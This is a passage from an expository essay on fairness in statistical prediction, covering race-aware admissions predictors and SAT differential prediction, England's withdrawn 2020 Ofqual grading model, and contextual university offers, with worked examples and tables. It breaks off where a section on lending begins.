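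The guarantee applies to predicted chances, not to decisions. If the music college admits everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it admits 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women, whether or not the predictor uses sex. If the number of places is fixed, using sex can help either men or women. With 1,200 places, a college using the sex-aware predictor gives the last 200 to women who failed the initial test, so the raw-score cut-off is lower for women. With 500 places, it gives them all to men, because men who passed have a predicted chance of 90.7% and women who passed have one of 90.3%.

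A second example in the same paper shows how much a yes-or-no cut-off can magnify a small difference. Among applicants for a job, 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a maths degree, and the rest have a statistics degree. Mathematicians have a 51% chance of passing a hiring test and statisticians 49%, so the average predicted chances of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. An employer who accepts everyone above 50% will accept all the mathematicians and none of the statisticians, and therefore 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Adding sex as an input changes nothing, because it doesn't improve the prediction once the degree is known. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their predicted chance would keep the gap in acceptance rates at 1.2 points, but few employers would want to hire by lottery.

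### Wanting diversity and predicting well

American colleges face a harder case, because average college grades differ between racial groups and many colleges want a diverse class for its own sake. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) concluded that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." They argued that such a college should keep the same predictor and change only how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

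Suppose a college values good grades and also values having more students from group B. All the classes it could admit with exactly 50 students from group B are equally diverse, so it should prefer the one with the best expected grades. That class contains the 50 group B applicants with the highest predicted grades, and the group A applicants with the highest predicted grades fill the remaining places. The same reasoning applies to any other number of group B students. How much the college values diversity therefore determines how many applicants it admits from each group, but not how it ranks applicants within a group. It wants to rank them with the most accurate predictor available, which normally uses race.

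Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, represent the preference as a weight on each group's successes. The college admits an applicant if the group's weight multiplied by the applicant's predicted chance of success reaches a threshold that is the same for all groups. If a success counts as 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B, and the college fills its places at a threshold of 60%, the cut-offs are 60% for group A and 48% for group B. This is affirmative action in the narrow sense, and the weight measures its strength.

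Much other research adjusts the predictor itself. One study, described in the American Educational Research Association's release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, used data on 15,244 students to test several techniques for reducing bias in predictions of college success. None of them eliminated the disparities on every measure of fairness, which was to be expected because those measures conflict when base rates differ. The predictor is also the wrong place to intervene, according to the argument by Kleinberg and colleagues.

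Kleinberg and colleagues simulated admissions with the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS:88), which followed a nationally representative sample of American eighth-graders into adulthood. They wanted to avoid admitting students who would earn a college grade average below 2.75 on a four-point scale. They compared predictors that were given the student's race with predictors that were given only information such as school grades and test scores. According to an opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed, the race-aware procedure admitted a more diverse class and fewer students who went on to get low grades. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as a gain in both equity and efficiency.

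Adding race to the predictor improved both outcomes in the simulation because the race-blind predictor ranked Black applicants in the wrong order. Test scores and other inputs were related to college grades differently for Black and white students, but the blind predictor used one formula fitted to everyone. If race had only shifted each group's predictions up or down by a fixed amount, a college could have admitted the same classes with the blind predictor by setting different cut-offs.

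An invented case shows how that happens. Suppose a college predicts grade averages from an exam and from school grades, each marked out of 10. In the large group A, the best formula is 2.0 + 0.10 × exam + 0.05 × school grades. In the small group B the two weights are reversed. A formula fitted to everyone will be close to group A's, since most of the students are As. Now take two applicants from group B:

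| | Exam | School grades | Prediction from A's formula | Prediction from B's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 8 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Second applicant | 5 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.05 |

If one place is left for a B, it goes to the first applicant under the blind predictor and to the second under the accurate one. Lowering the cut-off for Bs does not help, because the blind predictor still ranks the first applicant above the second. Only a predictor that uses group membership can rank them correctly. The gain depends on how much the two formulas differ and how many applicants near the cut-off change places.

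The theorem assumes that the people using the predictor want what society wants. An employer or college that wants to keep a group out could misuse information about group membership. Rambachan and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and argue for disclosure of the training data, the training procedure and the decision rule instead of a ban on inputs. A regulator who can see all three can check which characteristics predict the outcome, and can require biased and unbiased firms facing the same applicants to make the same decisions. They prove this only for the case where the groups do equally well, on average, once the other characteristics are known.

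### Which applicants the tests overpredict

The opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed treats the simulation as support for race-conscious admissions. Its author explains the result by comparing two students who both score 1400 on the SAT, one who took it once without preparation and one who took it three times with weekly tutoring. The score is more impressive from the first student. If race is a sign of how much preparation an applicant had, an accurate predictor would set a lower SAT cut-off for disadvantaged minorities.

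This is the biased exam from the previous section, and it can be checked against college grades. The usual method, which the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed in 1968, is to fit one formula to all students and look for groups that consistently get better or worse grades than it predicts. If the SAT understated the prospects of Black students, they would get better grades than the formula predicts.

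They get worse grades than predicted. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) ran this check on 223,858 students at 171 four-year institutions in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, a study for the College Board, which owns the test. The table shows students' actual first-year grades minus their predicted grades, averaged on the four-point scale, so a plus sign means that grades were underpredicted.

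| Group | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from school grades | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| White | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Black or African American | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| A parent with a graduate degree | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| No parent with a high-school diploma | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

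An accurate predictor of first-year grades that used these groups would therefore set higher cut-offs for men than for women, for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white and Asian applicants, and for applicants whose parents had little education than for those whose parents had more. Only women would get the kind of adjustment that supporters of group-aware prediction usually have in mind.

If each extra 100 points on the SAT goes with a grade average 0.2 higher, the gap of 0.28 between men and women would be worth about 140 points, the gap of 0.17 between Black and white students about 85, and the gap between Hispanic and white students about 40. Marini and colleagues call the mispredictions minor, which is a fair description of the averages. When they used both the SAT and school grades, the only group with an average error of at least a fifth of a standard deviation was Native Hawaiians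 and Pacific Islanders, of whom there were 319. But errors of this size can still decide the outcome for applicants near a cut-off.

Kelley's formula, which shrinks each mark towards the group's mean, implies that any imperfect test will overpredict for a group with a lower average, even if the test is unbiased. Overprediction is therefore not evidence that the SAT is biased in favour of Black students. Kelley's formula also explains why the error grows to 0.18 when the prediction uses only school grades and shrinks to 0.10 when it uses both grades and SAT scores. The group average adds more to a prediction when there is less information about the individual, so if a college drops the test, an accurate predictor that uses race will rely on it more heavily.

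Women in this sample scored lower than men on both parts of the SAT, by 39 points in maths and 11 in reading and writing, but their first-year grades were higher, averaging 3.11 against 2.91. Shrinkage towards a lower group average can't explain this, because women's average grade is higher. Either the test understates how well women will do, or first-year grades depend partly on something the test doesn't measure, such as steady work.

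The national pattern does not hold at every college. Higher Ed Dive reported on an analysis of 475,000 students at 176 colleges, in which the maths section mispredicted grades by gender at 16% of the colleges and mispredicted Latino students' grades relative to white students' at 19%. A college would have to fit the formula to its own students to know what its cut-offs should be. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds at several of the most selective colleges. This is also evidence against the idea that these students have more promise than others with the same score, at least as measured by first-year grades.

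Adding race could increase diversity in the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues because their theorem lets the college choose a separate cut-off for each group. With race included, the predictor ranks Black applicants more accurately, so the college can admit the same number of them with fewer low grades, or admit more of them with the same number of low grades as before. If the college instead used one predicted-outcome cut-off for everyone, the overprediction in the College Board's data suggests that adding race would tend to reduce the number of Black students it admitted. The simulation is a good argument for letting colleges see race when they already want a diverse class, but it does not show that accuracy alone would produce one.

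### Grades as a biased label

Cleary's check assumes that college grades measure performance fairly. If the grades are unfair to a group, the check will show overprediction even when the test was right. Marini and colleagues list explanations for overprediction that other researchers have proposed, including earlier schooling, how well students settle in at college, the courses they choose and measurement error. They note that it is hard to isolate any one of these. The explanations have quite different consequences for admissions. Weaker preparation is a reason to expect lower grades from a student at any college, whereas a college that supports some students badly has caused part of the gap it is predicting.

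Course choice alone can distort the comparison, because some subjects are graded more generously than others. In *Pre- and Post-Covid College Readiness* (Westrick, Marini and Shaw, 2025), students who started college in 2017 averaged 2.72 in maths courses and 3.40 in health sciences. Two equally able students can therefore have quite different averages, and a group that chooses more generously graded subjects will look underpredicted. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* deals with this by examining performance in specific courses as well as overall averages.

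Grades also change over time. Westrick and colleagues found that the average SAT score at 22 institutions fell from 1219 for students who started in 2017 to 1206 for those who started in 2021, while the average first-year grade rose from 3.10 to 3.20. A predictor trained on the first cohort would have underpredicted the second cohort's grades. Scores fell more among underrepresented minorities than among other students, which would reduce the overprediction of their grades, but their college grades rose less, which would increase it. The 2019 figures may therefore no longer give the correct size of the overprediction.

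Hiding the group from a predictor trained on biased labels can make things worse, as an example from Ashurst and colleagues shows. Human reviewers score applicants with degrees in maths and statistics. Both degrees deserve a 5, but the reviewers add a point for every man and subtract one for every woman. Of the mathematicians, 80% are men, and of the statisticians, 80% are women. A predictor given only the degree will learn to score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The reviewers' bias against women becomes a penalty for statistics degrees, which also lowers the scores of men who hold them.

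A predictor that also sees the applicant's sex will give 6 to every man and 4 to every woman, whatever their degree. Nobody should hire on those numbers without correcting them. But the predictor now treats the degrees equally and the bias is visible, so an employer who knows its size can remove it. This is the intuition behind Rambachan and colleagues' extension of the theorem to biased labels. As long as the records contain some information about the true outcome, a decision-maker who wants fair results will use them, with the group included, and correct for the bias afterwards.

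The correction is difficult because it requires an estimate of how biased the records are. Grades alone cannot provide that estimate, just as a college could not work out from average exam marks how much of a gap was due to bias. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, though they acknowledge that this is often false. First-year grades are convenient because every college records them, but a college that cares about graduation, or about what its students do at age forty, could have quite different cut-offs.

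### Applicants who have no grades

Colleges have college grades only for students who enrolled, and they did not choose those students at random. This selection can create a difference between groups that does not exist among the applicants.

Suppose that in both group A and group B, half the applicants with an SAT score of 1300 have strong references and would average a GPA of 3.2 at college, while the other half would average 3.0. Under affirmative action, the college admits all of these Bs but only the As with strong references. The enrolled As then average 3.2 and the enrolled Bs 3.1. A predictor that uses only the score and the group will predict a GPA 0.1 higher for As, and it will set a higher cut-off for Bs. So a policy meant to favour Bs can produce data that seem to justify a higher cut-off for them. If the predictor also uses the references, the difference between the groups disappears.

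This could explain some of the overprediction in the College Board's figures, and Marini and colleagues mention affirmative action as one of the proposed causes. But it can hardly explain the overprediction of men's grades by itself, unless many colleges also favoured men.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, had unusually good data for dealing with both problems. The data cover 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, of which only 2,159 led to enrolment. Their main outcome is the average grade in two required first-semester courses, economics and statistics, so course choice does not affect it. For applicants who did not enrol, they estimated these grades from the fullest information they had, including demographic details.

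These estimates depend on the assumption that applicants who look alike on paper would get similar grades. The assumption is more plausible because a model using the same information, when given one admitted and one rejected applicant, would pick the admitted one 89% of the time. This leaves limited room for admissions staff to have acted on something the researchers could not see. The results were also similar when the researchers used only enrolled students, and when they used only applicants with at least a 10% chance of being admitted and enrolling.

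### Better predictions, similar decisions

The same study shows that a much better predictor can improve the admitted class only slightly. The programme used the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Adding GRE scores to past grades and measures of the strength of the applicant's university roughly doubled the share of variation in grades that the model explained, from 18% to 35%. But when Gaebler and colleagues used each model to admit its top 20%, the average grade of the class rose only from 3.58 without GRE scores to 3.63 with them.

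Most applicants are well above or well below the cut-off, so a better prediction does not change their result. The two models disagreed about 13% of applicants, most of whom were close to the cut-off and had similar prospects. When Gaebler and colleagues added 396 details from transcripts, references, CVs and essays, the test added only 0.03 grade points. They left race out of these models because of the law, but including it would probably raise a class's average grade very little, since race shifts predicted grades by about a tenth of a point in the College Board's figures.

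Removing race from an admissions model can change who gets in. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) used four years of data from a selective American college to study a model that ranks applicants so that admissions staff know whose files to read first. Removing race made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully raising its academic merit. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, put the fall in the share of underrepresented minorities in the top tenth at 62%, and the rise in the average SAT score at no more than 10 points.

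This resembles the result by Kleinberg and colleagues but has a different explanation. According to Lee and colleagues, models that rank applicants are usually trained on past admissions decisions, so a race-aware model will repeat any racial preference the staff had. The accuracy of such a model therefore doesn't justify its cut-offs. Removing race from it discards information about the staff's preferences, which is what opponents of those preferences want, whereas removing race from a model that predicts grades discards information about grades.

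One such system, GRADE, ranked graduate applicants at the University of Texas at Austin until 2020. Its developers said it selected on academic merit. The university dropped it after critics objected that it reinforced earlier decisions and gave weight to the prestige of an applicant's previous university.

Lee and colleagues also found that chance strongly affects such rankings. They retrained each model many times on random resamples of the same data, and at most 9% of applicants were in the top 20% every time. Removing race made the ranking less stable for most applicants, and on average for Asian, white and Hispanic applicants. Whichever inputs a model uses, the scores of two applicants on either side of a cut-off may differ by less than the random variation between retrainings.

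A college that may not use race but still wants diversity can also distort its predictor on purpose. In a 2006 analysis, Fryer, Loury and Yuret found that such a college will put less weight on academic traits that predict performance and more on social traits that are correlated with race. Using data from several selective institutions, they estimated that the short-run loss, compared with using race openly, is about as large as the loss from ignoring standardised tests. The theorem about keeping the same predictor therefore holds only for a college that is free to set separate cut-offs. A college without that freedom may well prefer a less accurate predictor, because it has no other way to get the class it wants.

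### How large the actual preferences were

The simulations show how a college could use race. To estimate how colleges actually used it, Sirolly and colleagues collected self-reported data on more than 650,000 applicants to over 1,300 colleges. They fitted a model of admissions decisions for 2012 to 2020, using school grades, test scores, class rank, home state, gender and race. Many applicants applied to several colleges, so the model could partly allow for strengths missing from the data, such as references. They then recalculated the decisions as if every applicant were white, using each college's own admissions standard to account for the number of places.

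In the simulation without race, the share of African Americans among admitted students fell by 38% and the share of Hispanics by 27% at the most selective colleges, where enrolled students average at least 1400 on the SAT. The effect was smaller in the next two tiers. Sirolly and colleagues found no meaningful racial preference in the two least selective tiers, which enrol more than three-quarters of students, so the dispute over racial cut-offs has little practical effect at the colleges most American students attend.

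Estimates for individual colleges can be larger. Sirolly and colleagues cite Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, economists who used records released in the lawsuits against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The economists estimated that without racial preferences, the African American share of admitted students would have fallen by 72% at Harvard. At North Carolina, it would have fallen by 88% among out-of-state applicants and 36% among residents.

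In the simulation by Sirolly and colleagues, the average SAT score at the most selective colleges rises by only about 10 points when race is removed. Because most of the class stays the same, this small rise is compatible with a large difference between the students who lose their places and those who replace them. Suppose Black and Hispanic students were a fifth of those admitted, and a third of them, about 7% of the class, lost their places. For the overall average to rise by 10 points, their replacements would need to score about 150 points higher on average. Supporters of affirmative action can point to the 10 points as a sign that it lowered the college's scores very little, while a rejected applicant will naturally look at the larger difference at the margin.

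Accurate prediction of grades cannot explain these preferences. Colleges gave Black and Hispanic applicants a better chance than white applicants with the same record, whereas a predictor of first-year grades based on the College Board's figures would do the opposite. Judged by predicted grades, even an identical SAT cut-off would have been slightly lenient towards Black applicants, and the actual cut-offs were more lenient than that. So this was affirmative action in the narrow sense. Colleges chose it deliberately and defended it mainly by the value of a diverse class. Part of the measured preference may have been a preference for poorer applicants, not for race, because Sirolly and colleagues had no data on family income or neighbourhood to separate the two. Their applicants had also chosen to report their results, and may not be typical.

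Many colleges have made tests optional, partly in the hope of admitting more minority students. In the same model, this raises the share of minorities admitted in the top three tiers by 5% to 10%. Sirolly and colleagues assume that a college gives applicants who withhold their score the average for everyone with the same school grades, regardless of race. Minority applicants score lower on average than others with the same grades, so this estimate tends to overstate their scores. If colleges also stop considering race, however, the African American share at the most selective colleges still falls by 34% and the Hispanic share by 21%.

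The simulation holds everyone's applications fixed and assumes that colleges change nothing else, so these figures are not forecasts. Enrolment records now give some evidence of what happened after the law changed. *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (2026) linked more than 12 million College Board test-takers to the colleges they entered. In the first year after the ruling, high-achieving minority students who went to college were up to 10 percentage points, or 14%, less likely to enrol at a highly selective one.

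## School records in England: the 2020 exam grades and contextual offers

American colleges may no longer consider race in admissions, but English universities openly use another group label, the school an applicant attended. Many accept lower grades from applicants whose schools have poor records. England's exam authorities also used school records in 2020, but to the opposite effect, because a poor record made it harder for a school's pupils to get an A.

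Both uses of school records can be accurate because they predict different things. The 2020 model predicted grades in A-levels, the exams most English university applicants take at 18, and pupils at weak schools tend to get lower grades. A university already has the A-level grades and wants to predict how the applicant will do in a degree. If weak teaching lowered an applicant's grades, they may do better at university than someone from a strong school with the same grades. The 2020 model's use of school records is an example of the pull towards a group's average in Kelley's formula, while contextual offers correct for a biased exam.

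### How the 2020 model worked

In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to produce grades with a national distribution similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual describes the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got and ranked the pupils from best to worst.

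The teachers' grades were generous. They would have given an A*, the top grade, to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and a B or better to 65%, compared with 51%. Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings more than their grades. It therefore used each school's record to determine how many of each grade the school received, and the ranking to decide who got them.

For each grade, the calculation was:

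predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. In Ofqual's worked example, 17 of 89 earlier pupils got an A or A*, so c is 19.1%.

The rest of the formula adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual sorted A-level pupils across the country into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16, and worked out how often each band got each A-level grade. At those national rates, 18.8% (p) of the school's earlier pupils and 22.5% (q) of its current pupils would have got an A or better. The factor r shrinks the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. In the example, 31 of the 35 current pupils had GCSE records, so r is 0.89.

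The predicted share is 19.1 + 0.89 × 3.7, or 22.4%. (Ofqual gives 22.7%, because a few of its figures change slightly between steps.) That is about eight of the 35 pupils, so the top eight in the ranking got an A or A*. Ranks 9 to 17 got a B, and so on down to the last pupil, who got no grade because a few pupils in earlier years had failed. Finally, the exam boards put everyone on a notional national mark scale and moved the grade boundaries so that national results would match the prediction for the subject.

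A pupil's own GCSE results could slightly change the number of As available to the class, but not the pupil's place in the ranking.

### The third-best pupil at a weak school

Suppose two schools each enter 20 pupils for a subject. In earlier years, 40% of pupils at the strong school and 10% at the weak school got an A or better. If the rankings are right and each pupil independently has their school's usual chance of an A or better, the chances are as follows.

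| | Strong school | Weak school |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks that get an A or better | 1 to 8 | 1 and 2 |
| Chance that the lowest of these would have earned one | 58% | 61% |
| Chance that the next pupil down would have | 40% | 32% |

At both schools, the model gives an A to the pupils who would more likely than not have earned one. The two schools therefore have roughly the same cut-off in predicted chances but very different cut-offs in rank, so the eighth-best pupil at the strong school gets an A while the third-best at the weak school gets a B. In almost a third of years, the third-best pupil at the weak school would have earned an A in the exam, but the model would never give them one.

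An exceptional pupil could lose out even more clearly. Suppose nobody at a school has had an A* in the subject for three years, and this year's class of 20 is like earlier ones except that one pupil is in the top GCSE band instead of the fifth. In Ofqual's example, 36% of pupils in the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. This pupil raises the class's predicted number of A*s from zero to about a third, which rounds down to none. Unless the national adjustment helps, the pupil gets an A at best. That is a sensible guess from GCSE results alone, because 64% of such pupils miss the A*, but the teacher may have good reason to be confident that this pupil would get one.

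### How Ofqual tested the model

Ofqual tested eleven models on 2019 data, for which it knew the real results, and counted how often each predicted a pupil's exact grade. Some used regression equations to predict marks or grades from GCSE results. Three, including the one Ofqual chose, started from the school's own past results. These three were consistently among the most accurate and were easier for four exam boards to run in the same way. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, the chosen model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects.

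These tests almost certainly overstate how accurate the model was in 2020. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. In 2020 it had to rely on teachers, whose estimates in earlier studies correlated with real grades at 0.76 to 0.85. Even when a predicted grade is within one grade of the correct one, the error can lose a pupil a university place.

Ofqual had also considered predicting each pupil's grade directly from their GCSE results. It rejected this partly because the correlation with A-level grades was only 0.57 to 0.71, and partly because overriding teachers' rankings with historical data might be "akin to profiling". The same objection applies, less directly, to a model in which earlier pupils' results determine the number of As.

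Ofqual decided not to give schools credit for improving, because improvement rarely continued. In an earlier analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools beat the national change two years running. Ignoring trends was probably right on average, but it hurt pupils at any school that really was getting better.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do. Ofqual therefore measured class size by the harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller number, of the 2020 entries and the total entries from earlier years. It used the teachers' grades when this mean was below 5, the model's grades when it was above 15, and a weighted mix in between. For example, a class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30% and the model's grades 70%.

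Pupils in small classes did well because teachers' grades were generous. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of A*s in Latin was 19 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in maths. Ofqual expected something like this and chose not to cancel out the extra high grades nationally, because that would have meant lowering the grades of pupils in larger classes.

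The share of entries graded A or better rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent schools, which charge fees, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges, which are mostly state-funded. Ofqual noted that changes differ between types of school in any year, but the small-class rule probably explains much of the difference between these increases, since small A-level classes are more common at independent schools. If so, independent schools gained this advantage because there was no reliable prediction for small classes, and accuracy cannot justify it.

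### The withdrawal

The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had given (about 281,000 of 718,276) and raised 2.2%. Most changes were by one grade, but 3.5% of grades fell by two or more.

The results came out on 13 August 2020, and students protested. Many objected that an able pupil could lose a grade, and with it a university place, because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Four days later Ofqual stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Every pupil instead got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

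Critics also said that the model marked down poorer pupils, but the comparison with teachers' grades only partly supports this. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), Ofqual reports that the reductions at A and A* were larger for better-off pupils, while those at lower grades were larger for poorer pupils. Ofqual's tests on 2019 data had also found that a school's social mix had little effect on accuracy. The objection about individuals is harder to answer, because a model can be right on average about every kind of school and still deny a particular pupil any chance of the grade they would have earned. Most people also expect an exam grade to certify what a pupil has done, which even an accurate forecast cannot do.

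Teachers had given an A or better to 37.7% of A-level entries, so under the replacement at least that share received one, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Pupils whose teachers had followed the instructions cautiously now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been optimistic, which was the unfairness that Ofqual had wanted to remove.

### Lower offers for disadvantaged applicants

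English universities usually make offers before the exams, conditional on grades such as AAB. A contextual offer sets lower grades for applicants whose circumstances may have held back their results. The Sutton Trust, an education charity, reviews the practice in *Evidence review on university contextual admissions* (2026). The usual reduction is one or two grades, so an applicant might need ABB instead of AAB.

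Universities consider more than an applicant's school. Of 55 universities with public policies, 49 consider whether an applicant has been in care, 35 consider eligibility for free school meals, and 35 consider whether few people from the applicant's neighbourhood go to university. Only 19 use measures of the school.

Defenders say that contextual offers rest on a more accurate prediction of how applicants will do at university. Universities UK's *Contextual Admissions* (2026), guidance from the body that represents universities, says they recognise potential that exam results do not show. It reports that 49% of A-level results at independent schools in 2025 were an A or better, compared with 23% at academies, which are state schools, and 15% at further education colleges. The case for lower offers still depends on later degree results, because a gap in averages is not evidence of bias.

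### Degree results of students with the same grades

The best-known official evidence comes from HEFCE, which funded English universities until 2018. HEFCE (2014) found that state school pupils tended to get better degrees than independent school pupils with the same A-level grades. The study covered more than 130,000 students who started degrees in 2007/08, according to SecEd's *State school students out-perform private peers at university*. The pattern also held among students with the same GCSE grades. Among those with eight Bs, 52% of state school students got a first or upper second, the top two classes of degree, compared with 43% of independent school students, according to Times Higher Education's *State pupils on same grades as private counterparts 'get better degrees'*.

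HEFCE's *Differences in degree outcomes* (2015) repeated the comparison for students who graduated in 2013/14. Its figures can be used to estimate how many A-level grades the difference is worth, by finding the independent school pupils who did about as well in their degrees as state school pupils with lower grades.

| State school pupils | First or upper second | Independent school pupils with a similar result | First or upper second | Difference in grades |
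|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 93% | AAA | 93% | none |
| ABB | 87% | AAB | 86% | one |
| BBC | 80% | ABB | 80% | two |
| BCC | 76% | BBB | 75% | two |

These figures support asking a state school pupil for two grades less than an independent school pupil on a course that normally asks for ABB, but they support no reduction on a course that asks for AAA. Yet contextual offers are especially common at the most selective universities. Of the 25 English universities with the highest entry requirements, 19 lowered their grade requirements for disadvantaged applicants, according to a 2023 review cited by the Sutton Trust.

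The lack of a gap at AAA may be partly an artefact of the data. The figures do not separate an A* from an A, and nearly everyone with three As gets a good degree, which leaves little room for a difference. The rates are also not adjusted for university or course, although HEFCE said the state school advantage remained after it controlled for other factors.

Critics have called contextual offers social engineering and disputed this evidence. A University of Buckingham report (2015) said the case for lower offers rested on weak evidence and faulty logic. It also pointed out that HEFCE had swapped the overall results for the two groups. The correct figures were that 82% of independent school pupils and 73% of state school pupils got a first or upper second. HEFCE admitted the mistake but said it did not affect the comparison of pupils with the same school grades, according to The Independent's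 *State school students 'get better degrees' than private school pupils*. The ISC, which represents independent schools, had also stressed its pupils' better overall results in the 2014 study.

The overall results are of little use in deciding what offer to make, because independent school pupils enter with higher grades. The University of Buckingham also put the state school lead at only three points among students with less than straight As. That figure combines students with many different sets of grades, and state school pupils more often have the lower sets. Among students with the same grades, the lead is between four and eight points at each combination from AAB to BCC.

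State school pupils made up 89% of the graduates in HEFCE's figures, so a standard offer based on how students usually perform already reflects how they perform. This is a more serious problem for defenders of contextual offers, because the evidence then supports asking independent school applicants for higher grades more than it supports asking a disadvantaged minority of state school pupils for lower ones.

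HEFCE's 2014 study found that, among students with ABB at A-level, 77% of those from the areas with the least child poverty got a first or upper second, compared with 67% of those from the areas with the most. HEFCE found the same pattern when it grouped areas by how many young people went to university. A predictor that used neighbourhood would therefore require higher rather than lower grades from applicants in poor areas. The increase could be nearly three grades, because HEFCE's later figures show a similar ten-point gap between state school pupils with ABB and those with grades a little above BCC.

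### Information or preference

Prediction alone can justify a lower grade requirement if students who just meet it do as well at university as students who just meet the standard one. If they do worse, the university is accepting a lower predicted outcome, which makes the offer affirmative action in the narrow sense. As with American college grades, the fair comparison is between students on the same course.

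The Sutton Trust's review has newer figures from individual universities:

| University | Outcome | Contextual entrants | Standard entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | First or upper second | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| Durham | Passed first year | about 93% | 96.4% |
| Strathclyde | Completed the degree | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Bristol's results are consistent with lower offers that only corrected the grades. Durham reduced its offers by one or two grades, and its contextual entrants did slightly worse and got fewer firsts, so the reduction was probably a little larger than the evidence supports. The London School of Economics found a similar small shortfall in the first year. The 15-point gap at Strathclyde, in Scotland, looks like a substantial preference, though results varied between faculties.

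None of these comparisons settles the matter, because they compare averages rather than results at the cut-off. Some people with a contextual offer get the standard grades anyway, so their results are not evidence about the effect of the lower grade requirement. Researchers can get better evidence by studying applicants near the cut-offs of a single course, as the next section describes.

A study at Birmingham compared accountancy and finance students with the same entry qualifications. Those who had earned a contextual offer by passing the university's access scheme did better in every year of the degree than those who had not taken part. This supports lowering the entry requirement somewhat for people who pass the scheme, but it does not show by how much. The scheme may have selected the most determined applicants or taught them useful skills, so the result may not apply to people who qualify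 by postcode alone.

Nottingham usually lowers its offer by one grade for applicants who qualify through their area and by two for those who qualify through free school meals. HEFCE's evidence suggests that the area-based reduction is more than accurate prediction would justify, since students from poor areas did worse than other students with the same grades. But that evidence is old, and Nottingham's own results could be different. Northumbria makes its standard offer to some applicants whose teachers predict them grades below the requirement. This gives them a chance to apply without lowering the cut-off.

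### The 2026 guidance

The Universities UK guidance rates school data as moderately reliable and says universities should not use them in isolation or make assumptions about applicants based only on school averages. Ofqual's model had done almost the opposite, using a school's average to limit how many of its pupils could get each grade.

Under the guidance, universities should ask what level of attainment a student needs to succeed on the course, and should not lower an offer so far that it puts that success at real risk. The government takes a similar position. Josh MacAlister, an education minister, wrote in *Universities* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, that universities make their own admissions decisions but must admit students who are likely to succeed.

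A minimum of this kind lets a university give preference to disadvantaged applicants. If students with BBB have an 80% chance of a good degree and students with AAB have a 90% chance, a university could decide that 80% is good enough and offer BBB to disadvantaged applicants only. Each of them would probably get a good degree, but would be less likely to than someone who just met the standard offer of AAB. The Sutton Trust openly describes this as the "minimum preparedness" approach, in which a university can favour underrepresented applicants once they are above the threshold. This policy is reasonable for a university that values wider access, but the argument that contextual offers simply measure potential better does not justify it.

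Some critics claim that contextual offers favour applicants by race. GB News' *Universities accused of giving non-white teenagers lower offers* reports this accusation and the universities' replies that the offers recognise barriers and potential. Nick Hillman, director of the Higher Education Policy Institute, suggested in the article that universities might see the offers as "a quick fix" for diversity targets. Only two of the 55 universities in the Sutton Trust's count use ethnicity as a criterion, so it can directly explain few of the lower offers.

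The rules are still changing. The University of Manchester's *Contextual admissions eligibility updates for 2027E* (2026) announces new eligibility criteria for 2027 applicants, based on a broader range of data. The Higher Education Access and Participation Task and Finish Group is due to keep working on proposals for the government until January 2027.

Nobody can yet tell from national data how much of the typical reduction reflects information about applicants. UCAS, which handles university applications, and HESA, which collects student records, do not record who received a contextual offer. *Be clear on contextual admissions policy, universities told* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that this prevents a robust national evaluation. If the two bodies recorded each student's offer, A-level grades and degree result, anyone with access to the data could compare the degree results of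 students on the same course who just met a standard offer and those who just met a contextual one.

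## Lending rules that equalise approval between groups

Information and preference are easier to separate in lending than in university admissions. Credit bureaus record each person's score and whether they later paid their debts, including those to other lenders, so researchers can calculate the results almost any lending rule would have produced. They can also impose equality between groups and measure what it costs.

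### A lender that only wants profit

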